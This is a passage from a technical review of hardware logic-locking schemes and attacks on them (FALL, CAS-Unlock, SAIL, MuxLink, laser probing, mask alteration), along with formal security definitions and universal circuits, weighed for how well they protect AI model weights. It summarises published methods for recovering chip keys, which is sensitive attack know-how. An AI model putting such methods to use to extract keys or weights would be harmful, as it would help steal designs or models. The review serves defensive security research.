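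The calculation assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the pattern. But the attacker in the paper has the netlist, and the designer had to build the pattern into it. If the secret in the small example were 1111 instead of 1001, the foundry would receive different gates. The theorem correctly describes what an attacker can learn from the chip's answers, but it doesn't cover what the attacker can learn from the gates.

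Sirone and Subramanyan's attack, FALL, exploited this omission about a year later. Synthesis software rearranges the gates so heavily that even someone holding the original circuit would struggle to spot the damaged part, but it must preserve what those gates compute. In the example, the damaged part computes "a and not b and not c and d". Raising a from 0 to 1 can switch this signal on but never off, and raising b can switch it off but never on. The direction therefore reveals whether a key bit is 1 or 0, whatever gates the software chose. The paper proves related properties for larger values of h.

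FALL defeated 65 of 80 locked circuits, or 81%. In 58 of those 65, it left a single candidate key, so it needed no working chip. The 90% figure in the paper's abstract is the share of successful attacks that needed no chip. Across all 80 circuits, the netlist alone was enough in about 73%.

When several candidates remain, an attacker with an unlocked chip can find the right one quickly, even if the lock resists the SAT attack. In the four-bit example, one query is enough to confirm the correct key. SFLL slows a search through all the keys, but an attacker with a shortlist doesn't need to search them all. FALL assumes, as is standard in the field, that the attacker knows which scheme the designer used and can tell key inputs from ordinary ones.

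*GNNUnlock* (2020) reports that FALL and another netlist-only attack recovered no keys at some settings of SFLL. Those settings gave the best protection against removal, but by SFLL's own formula they are also the weakest against the SAT attack. GNNUnlock uses a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that takes the gates and the wires between them as input, to recognise the protective logic so that an attacker can remove it.

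### Locks that claimed to leave no traces

SFLL's designers acknowledged in *Implementing SFLL With No Structural Traces* (NYU Abu Dhabi, 2018) that the first chip depended on synthesis tools and left traces of the key. In a new chip, they stripped the function by deleting logic instead of adding any, and they stated that nothing remained for an attacker to exploit. FALL did not cover this variant.

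SFLL-rem, a later lock that also deletes logic, resisted attack in a global logic-locking competition. But in 2021 Han and two of SFLL's designers, Yasin and Rajendran, showed how synthesis exposes SFLL-rem's key.

Patnaik, Limaye and Sinanoglu (another of SFLL's designers) then tried to break the whole family at once in *Hide & Seek* (2022). They recovered the key to every one of 30,000 circuits locked with 14 "provably secure" schemes. No published attack had recovered a key from nine of those schemes before. The netlist was enough when an academic synthesis tool had produced the circuit. Otherwise the attacker sometimes also needed a working chip, so not every key was recovered from the netlist alone.

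Patnaik and colleagues distinguish algorithmic security, which concerns what an attacker can learn by querying the chip, from structural security, which concerns what they can learn by studying the gates. The schemes had proofs only of algorithmic security. The paper also finds that some keys are easier to recover than others in schemes with the secret built into the gates. It recommends that designers run its attacks on new locks, which takes a few minutes. A lock that withstands them may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

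For hardware that guards model weights, it matters whether the secret affects the circuit's layout. The designer writes an SFLL key into memory after manufacture, but the gates already depend on it. A chip can generate its own key for decrypting weights, or receive one after manufacture, without any change to its gates, so studying the netlist would not reveal that key. Studying the netlist could, however, reveal a secret that the designer had built into the circuit of every chip.

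### CAS-Lock and the all-zero key

CAS-Lock came from a team that included Xu and Shakya, who had devised the bypass attack. It keeps Anti-SAT's two opposing blocks but builds them from chains of AND and OR gates. This was meant to make wrong keys cause more errors, which would defeat the bypass attack, while keeping the SAT attack slow.

*CAS-Unlock* (Sengupta and Sinanoglu, 2019) showed that anyone can activate a CAS-Locked chip without the secret key, a working chip or even the netlist. A key of all zeros or all ones opened the lock, which its designers had checked against elaborate solvers. These keys work because the lock's two-block design, like Anti-SAT's, accepts any key whose two halves are equal.

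Recovering a key from the circuit alone is worse than leaking the design, because a dishonest foundry could use the key directly on surplus chips. A delivery protocol like EPIC's could still prevent that.

In 2021, Sengupta, Limaye and Sinanoglu also broke later versions of CAS-Lock by analyzing their netlists, and warned that Anti-SAT and SFLL have similar implementation problems (*Breaking CAS-Lock and Its Variants by Exploiting Structural Traces*). *DIP Learning on CAS-Lock* reports a different attack that recovers the exact key and the arrangement of AND and OR gates with 100% success, without structural analysis.

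### Models that predict key bits

The attacks on SFLL and CAS-Lock exploit the mathematics of those particular locks. Machine-learning attacks apply to ordinary key gates and need only many locked circuits whose keys are known. Attackers can make these circuits themselves, because they know the locking method and can choose the keys.

Without a disguise, the type of an EPIC key gate gives away its key bit, so designers ran the locked circuit through synthesis again and hoped that the software would hide the type. Chakraborty, Cruz and Bhunia (2018), in *SAIL*, measured how much it hid. They examined 3,720 key gates with their surroundings:

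- In 36.5% of cases the software changed nothing.
- In 57.3% it changed only the neighbouring gates.
- In 6.2% it changed the key gate itself.

The changes were also repetitive. Six rules accounted for 41% of them and 180 rules for 90%, so a model could learn to reverse them. SAIL completely restored 75% of neighbourhoods. Its average score for recovering the original structure was 84%, which includes part credit for neighbourhoods with one or two wrong gates. These percentages measure circuit structure, so they are not comparable with the 50% of key bits that an attacker would get right by guessing at random.

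SnapShot predicts the key bits directly. *Challenging the Security of Logic Locking Schemes* (Sisejkovic, Merchant and colleagues, 2020) reports an average accuracy of 82.6%, 10.5 percentage points better than the previous attack. The tests included modules of a RISC-V processor that had already been made in silicon.

An accuracy of 82.6% is far above guessing but doesn't unlock a chip, because about 22 bits of a 128-bit key would be wrong. If the errors fell at random and the attacker didn't know where, about 85 bits of uncertainty would remain, still far too many to search. A real attacker would do somewhat better, since a model assigns higher confidence to some bits than others. But the attacker can't easily confirm a guess without a working chip, and an attacker who has one can already break most of these locks with the SAT attack. The result matters most to a foundry that wants to understand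 a design before the chip goes on sale and can tolerate some mistakes.

OMLA, a later attack on XOR and XNOR locks, gives a graph neural network the key gate and the circuitry around it. According to *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025), such attacks work because synthesis makes local, predictable changes that depend on the key bit.

### Multiplexers and what a wrong wire leaves behind

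Designers responded by replacing XOR key gates with multiplexers, switches that pass on one of two input wires. Each multiplexer receives the true wire and a false wire from elsewhere in the circuit, and a key bit selects between them. The designer can connect the true wire to either input at random, so an attacker can't infer the key bit from the gate type.

The rest of the circuit can still reveal which wire is correct. If the attacker selects the wrong wire, the gates that fed the right one may become useless, and synthesis software will then delete them. SCOPE uses this effect by synthesising the circuit with a key bit set to 0 and to 1, then looking for differences in area and other measures. It needs no working chip and no training data. A later "resynthesis" attack makes the same comparison on many differently optimised versions of the circuit.

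A lock called D-MUX uses pairs of multiplexers to keep every gate connected whatever the key, and it resisted all the machine-learning attacks of its time. *MuxLink* (2021) broke it, along with a similar scheme called symmetric MUX locking. MuxLink estimates which of the two wires entering a multiplexer is more likely to be the true one, given how the rest of the circuit is connected. Engineers don't connect gates at random, so the true wire tends to look more likely. *Similarity-Based Logic Locking Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2023) reports that MuxLink is about 100% accurate on D-MUX for various designs, and proposes a new lock in response. MuxLink leaves a bit undecided when the two wires look about equally likely, so an obvious defence is to choose false wires that resemble the true ones.

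*UNTANGLE* (2021) applied the same idea to InterLock, which hides connections and was meant to slow down SAT solvers. That didn't protect it, because the attack doesn't use a SAT solver.

### Encrypting the gates

Karn and colleagues argue that these locks fail because designers add them only after the circuit is finished. They instead rewrite the circuit using only NAND and NOR gates, encode those gates as 0s and 1s, encrypt the resulting string with AES, and turn it back into gates. The scrambled circuit computes something else, so a second circuit corrects its outputs. Multiplexers hide how the two are connected.

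They compared this scheme with three earlier ones on 13 circuits of up to 10,696 gates, using only attacks that work from the netlist. The results for the new scheme were:

| Attack | What the score counts | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMLA | Correct key bits | About 50% on larger circuits, lower on small ones | 50% |
| MuxLink | Correct key bits | Often close to 50%, up to about 70% on some larger circuits | 50% |
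| SCOPE with resynthesis | Correct key bits, with undecided bits counted as wrong | About 32% | Not comparable |
| SCOPE with resynthesis | Correct key bits among those decided | Close to 50% | 50% |

The 32% overstates the defence's strength, because an attacker could guess every undecided bit at random. The last row is the fairer comparison. The 70% for MuxLink comes from a test in which the attacker could examine the two circuits separately, which Karn and colleagues consider a worst case, but it still means that some information about the key leaks.

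They also measured how well a graph neural network could recognise what the parts of a circuit do, which might help a saboteur choose where to put a Trojan. It scored 72% on unprotected circuits, 60% on a lock with randomised XOR gates, 57% on a version of D-MUX, 29% on programmable tables and 26% on the new scheme. So the XOR and D-MUX locks hid little of what the design was for, even if their keys were safe.

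The scheme doesn't have the usual strength of AES, because the key that unlocks the chip is not the AES key. It is a separate set of bits that control the outputs and their connections. The designers discard the AES key, since the chip never decrypts the scrambled gates. Karn and colleagues leave the case of an attacker who has a working chip to future work, and argue that resisting an attacker with fewer resources is the stronger achievement. That seems backwards when anyone, including an attacker, can buy a working chip.

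### Defences and attacks in 2026

Aksoy and colleagues, who had shown how to separate an AES circuit from the design it protected, published their own cipher-based lock in 2026. The output of a lightweight cipher supplies the secret pattern for an SFLL-type lock, and small programmable tables hide the wires between the two. Earlier cipher-based locks had taken up to 11.6 and 59.8 times as much area on a large test circuit. In the designers' own tests, the new lock withstood removal, SAT-based and structural attacks, and an attack on the cipher's equations.

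SCONE fared worse. This SFLL-style lock, from 2025, adds m extra inputs to a circuit that has n. Its designers, who include Srivastava of Anti-SAT and Rajendran of SFLL, argued that a brute-force search would grow from 2^n to 2^(n+m) possibilities. However, each extra input is an XOR of some original inputs. Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, illustrate the problem with three original inputs and two extra ones:

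e1 = x1 ⊕ x2, e2 = x2 ⊕ x3.

The first three of the five inputs determine the other two, so only eight of the 32 possible combinations occur. The same argument holds for any n and m, and the extra inputs add nothing to the search.

In one of SCONE's two versions, the chip computes the extra inputs itself, so the formulas are in the netlist. Saha and colleagues recovered these formulas exactly in every instance they tested, across ten standard circuits. This took under four minutes on an ARM Cortex-M0 with 400 extra inputs and about six hours on the largest circuit. They recovered only the encoding, so they still had to break the SFLL-style lock underneath to get the key.

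In the other version, a device outside the chip computes the extra inputs, and the netlist does not contain the formulas. Saha and colleagues do not claim to recover them. They tried to confirm the missing possibilities by sampling inputs, and succeeded in 10 of 16 settings. In the other six, valid inputs were so rare that a million tries did not yield enough. But they object that this version relies on keeping the encoding method secret, whereas a sound system should stay secure when everything except the key is public.

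Saha and colleagues also propose a repair that adds an AND term to each formula, so it is no longer a pure XOR. On 14 circuits, including the Cortex-M0, the SAT attack ran out of time, and FALL, their own new attack and the attack that had broken SFLL-rem all failed. Their own attack can only recover XOR formulas, so its failure was expected. They do not include an attack designed for the repaired version, and they describe the change as "not a complete proof" of security.

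## Can an attacker read the key from the chip?

The SAT attack and the structural attacks use the netlist, a working chip's outputs, or both. None of them involves opening the working chip to look for the key, because the usual attacker model forbids it. In 2022, Patnaik and colleagues assumed that an attacker cannot probe the tamper-proof memory or the registers that hold the key, and reported that researchers in the field agree on this. They call the model consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, under which only the key has to stay secret. But that principle concerns what an attacker knows at the start, and leaves open whether they can extract the key from a chip in their possession.

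### What a foundry can do

Locking is mainly a defence against dishonest foundries, and Engels and colleagues argue that the usual attacker model leaves out most of a foundry's abilities. A foundry owns electron microscopes, ion beams and scanning lasers to find out why chips fail. It has the layout, so it knows what lies beneath any point on the chip's surface. It also has the masks and the equipment to repair them. Engels and colleagues assume an attacker with all of this, along with locked and unlocked copies of the chip. A buyer can rent some of the same instruments but has no access to the masks.

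They also ask what a successful attack achieves, which most papers leave unclear. An attacker might activate any locked chip without modifying it, alter the manufacturing so that new chips are easy to activate, or recover the design without its lock. An attacker with only the recovered design would need a new set of masks, which costs far more than altering the existing ones.

Engels and colleagues conclude that probing and small mask changes, alone or together, defeat virtually every published scheme. They reached this conclusion by analysis, without attacking a real chip, so it depends on whether the physical methods work in practice.

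### Why a constant key is easier to read

Flash memory protects a stored key well because it holds data as trapped electric charge, which is hard to measure even with the best laboratory tools. But it doesn't protect the copy of the key that a locked chip keeps in its registers while running, or the wires that carry the key to the key gates.

To measure a briefly used cipher key, an attacker has to know when the chip loads it and pick a fast, faint signal out of noise. Averaging many measurements reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of measurements, but each one has to capture the chip at the same point in its operation. By contrast, an attacker can measure a locking key for as long as they like, without knowing the timing or controlling the chip's clock.

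In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021) needed between two and thirteen minutes for each laser image, and the data had to stay constant throughout. If a chip cleared its cipher key after a millisecond, the key would be missing from nearly all of the scan, unless the attacker could freeze the chip at the right moment. They add that some cipher hardware doesn't clear its key registers after use, so it lacks this protection.

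A chip that guards model weights can decrypt the weight file once, when it loads the model, and then clear the key. But the decrypted weights stay in its memory, where an attacker may also reach them. If the chip instead keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them as it computes, it needs the memory key all the time, and that key is as exposed as a logic lock's.

### Reading keys with a laser

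Engineers developed optical probing to debug chips. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a laser can shine through the back of a chip, and the voltages in the transistors slightly change the light that reflects back. An attacker can measure these changes without touching the circuit. In many modern packages, the back of the silicon is already exposed or lies under a removable heat sink.

In 2020 Rahman, Tajik and colleagues, in *The Key is Left under the Mat*, used optical probing to read locking keys from a 28-nanometre chip. (The figure names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean smaller transistors.) The chip was an FPGA, which its buyer can configure to act as almost any circuit. They recovered an 8-bit key from a toy design and then all 32 key bits of a standard test circuit with 596 gates. They did this without the layout, identifying the key registers by looking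 for contents that stayed the same whatever the inputs. They estimate that a buyer without the layout would need at most eight working days at the microscope. Laboratories rent out such a microscope with an operator for about $300 an hour, so the attack would cost less than $20,000.

The experiment used a tiny circuit, which made the key easier to find. A large processor has many other registers whose contents rarely change, such as those that hold settings. Rahman and colleagues suggest using image-processing software to find the key on bigger chips, but they show it only on their toy design. An attacker without the layout also doesn't learn which register holds which key bit. If the attacker knows only that 64 bits of a 128-bit key are 1s, about 2^124 possible keys remain. A foundry has the layout, so it can trace each register to its key gate.

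Krachenfels and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need to understand a chip's layout to read its key. They wrote known keys into devices they owned and trained neural networks to tell from laser images whether a key bit was 0 or 1. They tested key memory on a 20 nm FPGA, the working memory of a 180 nm microcontroller and the registers of a 60 nm FPGA. None of these devices was running a logic lock. On the 20 nm device, 150 images were enough to locate all 256 key bits, and they took about five hours to capture. In most training runs, the networks then classified every test image correctly.

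Those test images came from the same device as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on a second chip with an unknown key. The 20 nm result is also less impressive than it sounds, because "20 nm" is the name of the chip generation, and each cell of that memory is about 3 micrometres across, 150 times larger. The method would still apply to chips that each have a different key, since all chips of one model share a layout. Training requires a specimen into which the attacker can write known keys. A chip that generates its own key and never accepts one from outside would make training harder, which is a reason to build weight-protecting hardware that way.

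Lasers can change key bits as well as read them. Strong logic locking protects its key bits by making them interfere with one another. In *AFIA*, Zhong, Jain and colleagues (2022) read a bit by forcing the bits that interfere with it to known values, so that it shows at the chip's output. A key of n bits needs at most n test inputs and, if every bit interferes with every other, n(n − 1)/2 forced faults, which is 8,128 for a 128-bit key. The attack also works on SFLL, because it doesn't search through keys or need a SAT solver. Zhong and colleagues showed on an FPGA that a laser could inject such faults, and simulated the rest of the attack.

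### Probing only part of the key

An attacker can recover the key without reading every bit of it. *A Combined Logical and Physical Attack on Logic Obfuscation* (Zuzak, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes CLAP, which uses laser measurements to rule out keys much as the SAT attack uses a chip's outputs. CLAP can measure any gate whose behaviour depends on the key, whereas earlier probing attacks measured only the key registers. A solver chooses the measurements that would eliminate the most keys, and the SAT attack then searches those that remain.

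Zuzak and colleagues tried this on four circuits of 880 to 9,767 gates, each locked in four ways: strong logic locking, Anti-SAT combined with strong logic locking, Full-Lock, and SFLL. On average, 21 scans fully determined 60.6% of the key bits and partly determined another 10.3%. The SAT attack then found the rest of every key in under 30 minutes. Probing alone found the whole key for the SFLL circuits, which the SAT attack alone could not have unlocked in any reasonable time. Probing found the fewest bits in the Full-Lock circuits, but enough for the SAT attack to find the rest.

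Zuzak and colleagues got these results by simulating the attack on circuits mapped to a 90 nm process, assuming that the laser could isolate a single gate. When they simulated a laser that could only resolve pairs of gates, the share of fully determined bits fell slightly, to 58.9%. They take this as a sign that the attack will keep working as transistors shrink, but the evidence is fairly weak because a real laser spot on a recent chip covers many more than two gates.

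### Do smaller transistors hide the key?

Tan, Karri and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security*, a paper whose contributors include several designers of locks, answer the probing results with an argument from optics. The smallest detail that a laser microscope can separate is about

R = 0.61 λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With a wavelength of 1,064 nm and an NA of 3, R is about 216 nm. At 7 nm and below, several gates contribute to each point of the image, and Tan and colleagues think it would be very hard or impossible to work out key bits from the mixture.

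The group behind *The Key is Left under the Mat* later published figures that show how fast the problem grows. Rahman, Dipu and colleagues, in *CONCEALING-Gate* (2021), list the spacing between transistor gates in each generation and the width of the laser spot. Dividing one by the other gives the number of gates in a row that the spot covers:

| Chip generation | Spacing between gates | Under the spot of an ordinary lens | Under the spot of an immersion lens |
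|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 260 nm | about 6 | about 2 |
| 32 nm | 112 nm | about 13 | about 4 |
| 14 nm | 70 nm | about 21 | about 6 |

An immersion lens sits directly against the silicon and produces a smaller spot. Current AI accelerators are made on process generations of about 5 nm and below, so the spot would cover even more gates on them.

But the key on the 28 nm chip was read with an ordinary lens, whose spot should have covered more than a dozen closely packed gates. That probably worked because an FPGA's registers are further apart than those of a custom chip. The attacker's target is also a whole register, which is larger than a gate. Tan and colleagues themselves cite work that read the contents of memory on a 14 nm chip. Visible light can resolve details of about 96 nm, but the attacker then has to thin the silicon to 10 to 30 micrometres without destroying the chip.

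Tan and colleagues also doubt that an attacker could easily find the key gates among ordinary logic, and suggest that designers pack them tightly or use heavily doped silicon, which absorbs infrared light. Engels and colleagues disagree that the gates would be hard to find, because a key register receives data only from memory and only at start-up, so someone with the netlist can narrow the search considerably. I expect small transistors to stop a buyer with a rented microscope well before they stop a foundry, but neither paper includes measurements of a locked chip at 7 nm.

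### A different key for each chip

Most locking schemes use the same key on every chip of a design, so reading it from one chip undermines the protection on all of them, whether the attacker uses a laser or, as in *TAAL* (2019), a hardware Trojan. A circuit called a key preprocessor reduces this danger by accepting a different key on each chip and converting it into the common key that the lock needs. EPIC's delivery protocol is the best-known example. An attacker who reads the common key can still unlock the netlist, but other chips reject any activation message without the designer's signature.

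A foundry can get around this by altering the masks. New masks often have defects, which foundries routinely repair, and Engels and colleagues cite a 2006 study that found repair cheaper and quicker than writing a mask. Repair equipment can also alter a mask so that a signal on the chip is constant. If that signal carries the randomness that makes each chip unique, the lock works identically on all chips from the altered mask, and a message that activates one activates them all. When the designer activates chips remotely, the foundry needs only one such message. When the designer activates them in-house, the foundry also has to obtain the common key, for example by probing.

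EPIC's protocol controls surplus chips only if the foundry builds the protocol's circuits as drawn. A foundry that plans to alter the masks must finish the genuine order first, or the designer may receive an altered chip. This is easy when the customer orders a whole production run at once, as military customers often do. A product that stays in production for years gives the foundry less opportunity, unless the foundry pays for a second set of masks.

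CLIP is the only scheme in Engels and colleagues' survey that gives each chip a different internal key. It derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences between transistors, so reading one chip's key doesn't reveal any other chip's. But even the designer has to test each finished chip to find its key, and CLIP's inventors acknowledge that a dishonest party could do the same.

| Attacker's aim and method | One key for all chips | EPIC's key preprocessor | CLIP |
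|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the design after reading a key | Succeeds | Succeeds | CLIP doesn't aim to prevent this |
| Activate surplus chips after reading one chip's key | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Activate surplus chips after also altering the masks | Succeeds without altering them | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The entries for altered masks are theoretical, since Engels and colleagues did not manufacture a chip.

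Giving each chip its own key would protect model weights less than it protects chip sales. A key taken from one AI chip could not decrypt a file meant for another, and a developer could stop sending new models to a chip it no longer trusts. But every chip that runs a model has to decrypt the same weights, so a thief needs to break into only one.

### Sensors, shields and decoys

Many protective meshes and sensors react when someone polishes, drills or cuts the chip, but optical probing through an exposed back requires none of that. Ordinary light sensors also do not detect the usual 1,300 nm laser, because its light has too little energy to free electric charges in silicon. The laser does warm the circuit slightly, and researchers have detected this with ring oscillators, small circuits whose speed changes with temperature. According to *CONCEALING-Gate*, such sensors use considerable area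 and power and often raise false alarms. In a data centre, a sensor that erased the keys at every false alarm would be expensive to operate.

*The Key is Left under the Mat* proposes further defences, including opaque coatings, tiny pyramids that scatter the light, and dummy registers that disguise the real ones. It doesn't test these defences, and it warns that a foundry could deactivate those built into the circuit.

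CONCEALING-Gate tests a defence that places extra gates beside those that carry the key and feeds them the opposite signals, so that the laser picks up activity whatever the key is. On the same type of 28 nm FPGA as before, laser probing revealed the key 0101 in an unprotected circuit but not once the extra gates were added. The test covered only a small circuit, and according to the paper the defence should hold mainly against people who haven't fully reverse-engineered the chip. A foundry would know which gates were decoys. The method is effective at 45 nm and below, according to the paper's calculations, because small transistors make neighbouring gates harder to tell apart.

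Defending against CLAP with such decoys would take many extra gates, because the designer would have to protect every gate that might reveal something about the key. The largest circuit that Zuzak and colleagues tested had an average of 5,828 such gates. With two extra gates for each, the defence would add about 11,700 gates to a circuit of 9,767.

### Cost, skill and reputation

Whether probing is worth the expense and difficulty depends on what the chip protects. A $20,000 attack might not be worthwhile against a cheap chip, but it would easily be worthwhile for the weights of a frontier model, even if it actually cost $2 million.

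Skill is probably the greater obstacle. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts under load, and its heat sink covers the surface that the laser has to reach, so an attacker would need to cool the chip another way or read the key while the chip was nearly idle. The FPGA in the 2020 experiment had no heat sink. Engels and colleagues accept that locking stops most attackers, including a single rogue employee at a foundry. Locking also stops a thief who intercepts the layout files but can't obtain any chips.

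The remaining reply, that a large foundry wouldn't risk its reputation, can't be tested in a laboratory. It is more persuasive for AI accelerators than for most chips, because only a few large foundries can make them and those foundries have a lot to lose. But a foundry's concern for its reputation doesn't protect the key from a customer, a cloud company's technician or a government that has the finished chip and a laser microscope.

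Tan and colleagues treat reading the key from the chip as a separate problem. They say locking protects a design during manufacture, and anti-tamper technology has to protect the chip afterwards. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Defense-in-Depth*, propose combining the two in six layers, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. Dividing protection between locking and anti-tamper technology in this way is reasonable for a chip whose main secret is its design. But a chip that holds model weights faces most of its danger after manufacture, when it is running in someone else's building, so most of its protection would have to come from the anti-tamper layers.

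## Which security claims survived, and how well were they tested?

*Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking* (Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2022) listed ten locks proposed after the SAT attack. Researchers had already published attacks on five of them. Seven of the ten had no formal definition of security, two had a flawed one, and only OneChaff, from 2021, had a usable one.

Not all five locks without a listed attack stayed safe. UNTANGLE defeats InterLock, and in 2023 another team attacked redaction, which moves sensitive parts of a chip into programmable hardware. Beerel and colleagues had warned that this could happen. SRCLock, a lock on their list, was meant to stop the SAT attack but was broken by an attack that used a more general solver.

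A security claim can survive for three reasons. It may have been proved, in which case it holds as long as its assumptions do. Capable people may have tried to break it and failed, which is evidence only for attacks up to that date and level of effort. Or it may be not yet attacked, which is hardly evidence at all. Papers on locking often call all three "secure". Designers' tests of their own locks count for something, but this section treats a lock as not yet attacked until somebody else has tried to break it.

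### Definitions that no lock could meet

A security proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker must fail to do, and that statement is useful even without a proof. Nobody has proved that the cipher AES is secure, but cryptographers agree on what a secure cipher should achieve, and AES has withstood decades of attempts to show that it falls short. Researchers had no such agreement on what a secure locking scheme should achieve.

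SFLL's designers offered one of the first definitions of security for logic locking. In the generalised form that Beerel and colleagues examine, no attacker who makes q queries may produce a working copy of any circuit with a probability above roughly q/2^λ, where λ sets the level of security. No lock can meet this definition, because it covers every attacker and every circuit. An attacker who ignores the lock and always submits the same adder, for example, succeeds with certainty when the secret design is that adder. To repair the definition, the design has to be chosen at random after the attacker's method is fixed.

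Shamsi, Pan and Jin's "best-possible" guarantee instead compares an attacker who has the locked netlist and a working chip with one who has only the chip and knows the circuit's size. If the two do about equally well, the netlist gave the first attacker no real advantage. But the formula requires this of every pair of attackers, and an attacker who always submits a circuit that outputs 0 will do worse than one who happens to submit the right design, whatever the lock. Masserova, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Locking - Connecting Theory and Practice*, note that Shamsi's team meant a comparison with the strongest possible learner, a sound idea that the formula failed to capture.

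A 2020 definition by Di Crescenzo and colleagues has the opposite fault, because every lock meets it. It requires only that, for each circuit, some attacker without the netlist can do as well as the attacker who has it. The attacker without the netlist may have the circuit built in, so a lock that sends the foundry the original, unprotected design counts as secure.

The OneChaff definition avoids both problems by drawing the design at random from a known class. Its weakness is that the attacker wins only by recovering the whole function. Beerel and colleagues exploit this with a lock for circuits made of two independent halves, which protects one half and leaves the other in plain view. The lock satisfies the definition because nobody can recover the whole circuit, but if the surrounding chip uses only the exposed half, the attacker has everything that matters.

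### Hiding which circuit was locked

Beerel and colleagues propose two definitions that count any information leak as a failure unless the designer declared it in advance. For instance, the designer might declare that the lock reveals the number of gates.

Their stronger definition, indistinguishability, is a guessing game. The attacker picks two circuits that agree on the declared information. Someone tosses a coin, locks one of the two and hands over the locked netlist, and the attacker guesses which circuit it contains. The lock is secure if, for every attacker within a stated time limit,

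Pr[the guess is right] ≤ 1/2 + δ,

where δ is a small number. With δ = 0.01, no attacker is right more than 51% of the time. Partial clues are enough to lose the game. If the netlist showed only whether the design contains a multiplier, the attacker could pick one circuit with a multiplier and one without, and win every time. The definition therefore also covers the saboteur who wants to know what a block does before placing a Trojan, a case that earlier definitions missed.

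The attacker in this game has no working chip. They already know both circuits, so querying a chip on a single input where the two differ would reveal which circuit it implements.

The other definition, simulation security, also gives the attacker a working chip. A "simulator" with only the chip and the declared information must be able to learn whatever an attacker can learn from the chip and the locked netlist, with a probability that differs by at most δ. The netlist therefore adds almost nothing to what a customer could learn from the declared information and from using the product. Masserova and colleagues independently reached nearly the same definition.

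Any lock that passes the guessing game also has simulation security, but a lock can have simulation security without passing the game. Suppose a sound lock has an extra wire that shows the circuit's output when all inputs are 0. A customer could learn that output with one query, so the wire reveals nothing extra and the lock still has simulation security. But a foundry without a working chip could use the wire to tell two circuits apart, so the lock fails the guessing game.

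### Why universal circuits pass

A universal circuit can be programmed to imitate any circuit up to a given size. Leslie Valiant described the first one in 1976. It contains gates that can each compute any of the 16 functions of two bits, and a network of switches that can route each gate's output to the gates that use it. A string of program bits sets the gates and switches.

A designer can lock a circuit by sending the foundry a universal circuit and keeping the program as the key. Two designs of the same size produce exactly the same locked netlist, so an attacker guessing which of the two it hides is right exactly half the time (δ = 0), even with unlimited computing power. Beerel and colleagues later corrected a mismatch between the theorem's wording and its proof, but the proof is only a few lines long, so a reader can check it.

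A general-purpose AI accelerator shares this property without any lock, because its layout is the same whatever model it will run.

The drawback of universal circuits is their size. A universal circuit for n gates needs on the order of n log n gates, and Valiant proved that no universal circuit can grow more slowly. The key also needs at least n log₂ n bits. For a circuit of 2^20 gates, about a million, that is 21 million bits, or 2.6 megabytes, while the tamper-proof memories on the market hold a few kilobytes.

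Beerel and colleagues also prove that a much shorter key requires a cryptographic assumption. A 128-bit key can turn a locked circuit into at most 2^128 different circuits, while there are at least 2^(21 million) designs of a million gates. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key and see which of the two candidate designs appears, so the lock can protect only against attackers with limited computing power. Specifically, any short-key lock that passes the guessing game yields a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

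Beerel and colleagues knew of no lock that relied on such an assumption, so they doubted that any of the short-key locks met their definition. The theorem doesn't imply that adding a cipher is enough, and it wasn't enough for the AES-fed lock that Aksoy's team broke.

Masserova and colleagues describe a way to keep the lock's key short. The designer encrypts the program bits with AES, stores the encrypted program on the chip and uses the AES key as the lock's key. A foundry trying to recover the program then has to attack AES itself. This design closely resembles a chip that stores encrypted model weights, and both are exposed at the same points.

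### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers attackers who examine the netlist, but not those who read the key from the chip with a laser. A universal circuit only gives the laser attacker more bits to read. Engels and colleagues raised the objection about physical attacks. Beerel and colleagues reply that definitions of secure encryption also leave out such attacks, so that designers can solve one problem at a time and add physical protection afterwards. That is a reasonable way to organise research, but it is less reassuring for a buyer, since a lock's key is easier to read than a briefly used cipher key.

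The proof also assumes a foundry that is curious but builds the chip as designed. Masserova and colleagues warn that a fully malicious foundry can always insert a Trojan that leaks the key once the chip is active, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent or detect this.

Both teams prove their results for circuits without memory, but real chips store values in registers between clock cycles. Masserova and colleagues suggest locking each block of logic between registers separately, while Beerel and colleagues leave a full treatment to future work.

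Like any other locking scheme, a universal circuit can't hide what a working chip's outputs reveal, and simulation security allows an attacker to learn that much. Whether the circuit resists an attacker who has a working chip depends on the hidden function, and the only evidence of such resistance is experimental.

### Testing universal circuits

In April 2026, Abideen, Garg and colleagues published what they describe as the first such tests in *Security Analysis of Universal Circuits as a Mechanism for Hardware Obfuscation*. They hid nine circuits, eight small standard benchmarks and one combination of several benchmarks. They ran six attacks that use a working chip, including the SAT attack, AppSAT and Double DIP, and two that use only the netlist. They gave each attack 48 hours.

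The attacks broke only s27, the smallest circuit, typically in about two minutes. The paper lists s27 with 7 inputs, so 128 queries would cover every possible input, and no lock could have protected it from someone with a working chip. On the other eight circuits, the attacks that use a working chip ran out of time. Two methods that still output a guess at the key got between 48% and 54% of the bits right, about the same as random guessing.

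The theorem predicts a score near 50% for the method that uses only the netlist, so such a score mainly confirms that the software built the universal circuits properly. No theorem covers attacks with a working chip, so the claim of security against them belongs in the "attacked and held" grade.

The share of correct key bits is also a poor measure for this kind of lock. Many different programs make a universal circuit compute the same function, since it rarely matters which of its interchangeable gates does which job. An attacker's program could therefore work perfectly and match only half the bits of the designer's program. On s27, the only circuit that was broken, one attack that used a working chip matched just 131 of 244 key bits. Comparing outputs would have been more informative, but Abideen and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

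The cost figures need care as well. Many attack programs can't handle circuits with memory, so Abideen and colleagues "unrolled" the circuits, replacing ten clock cycles with ten connected copies of the logic. Their table compares the original circuit with the universal version unrolled ten times:

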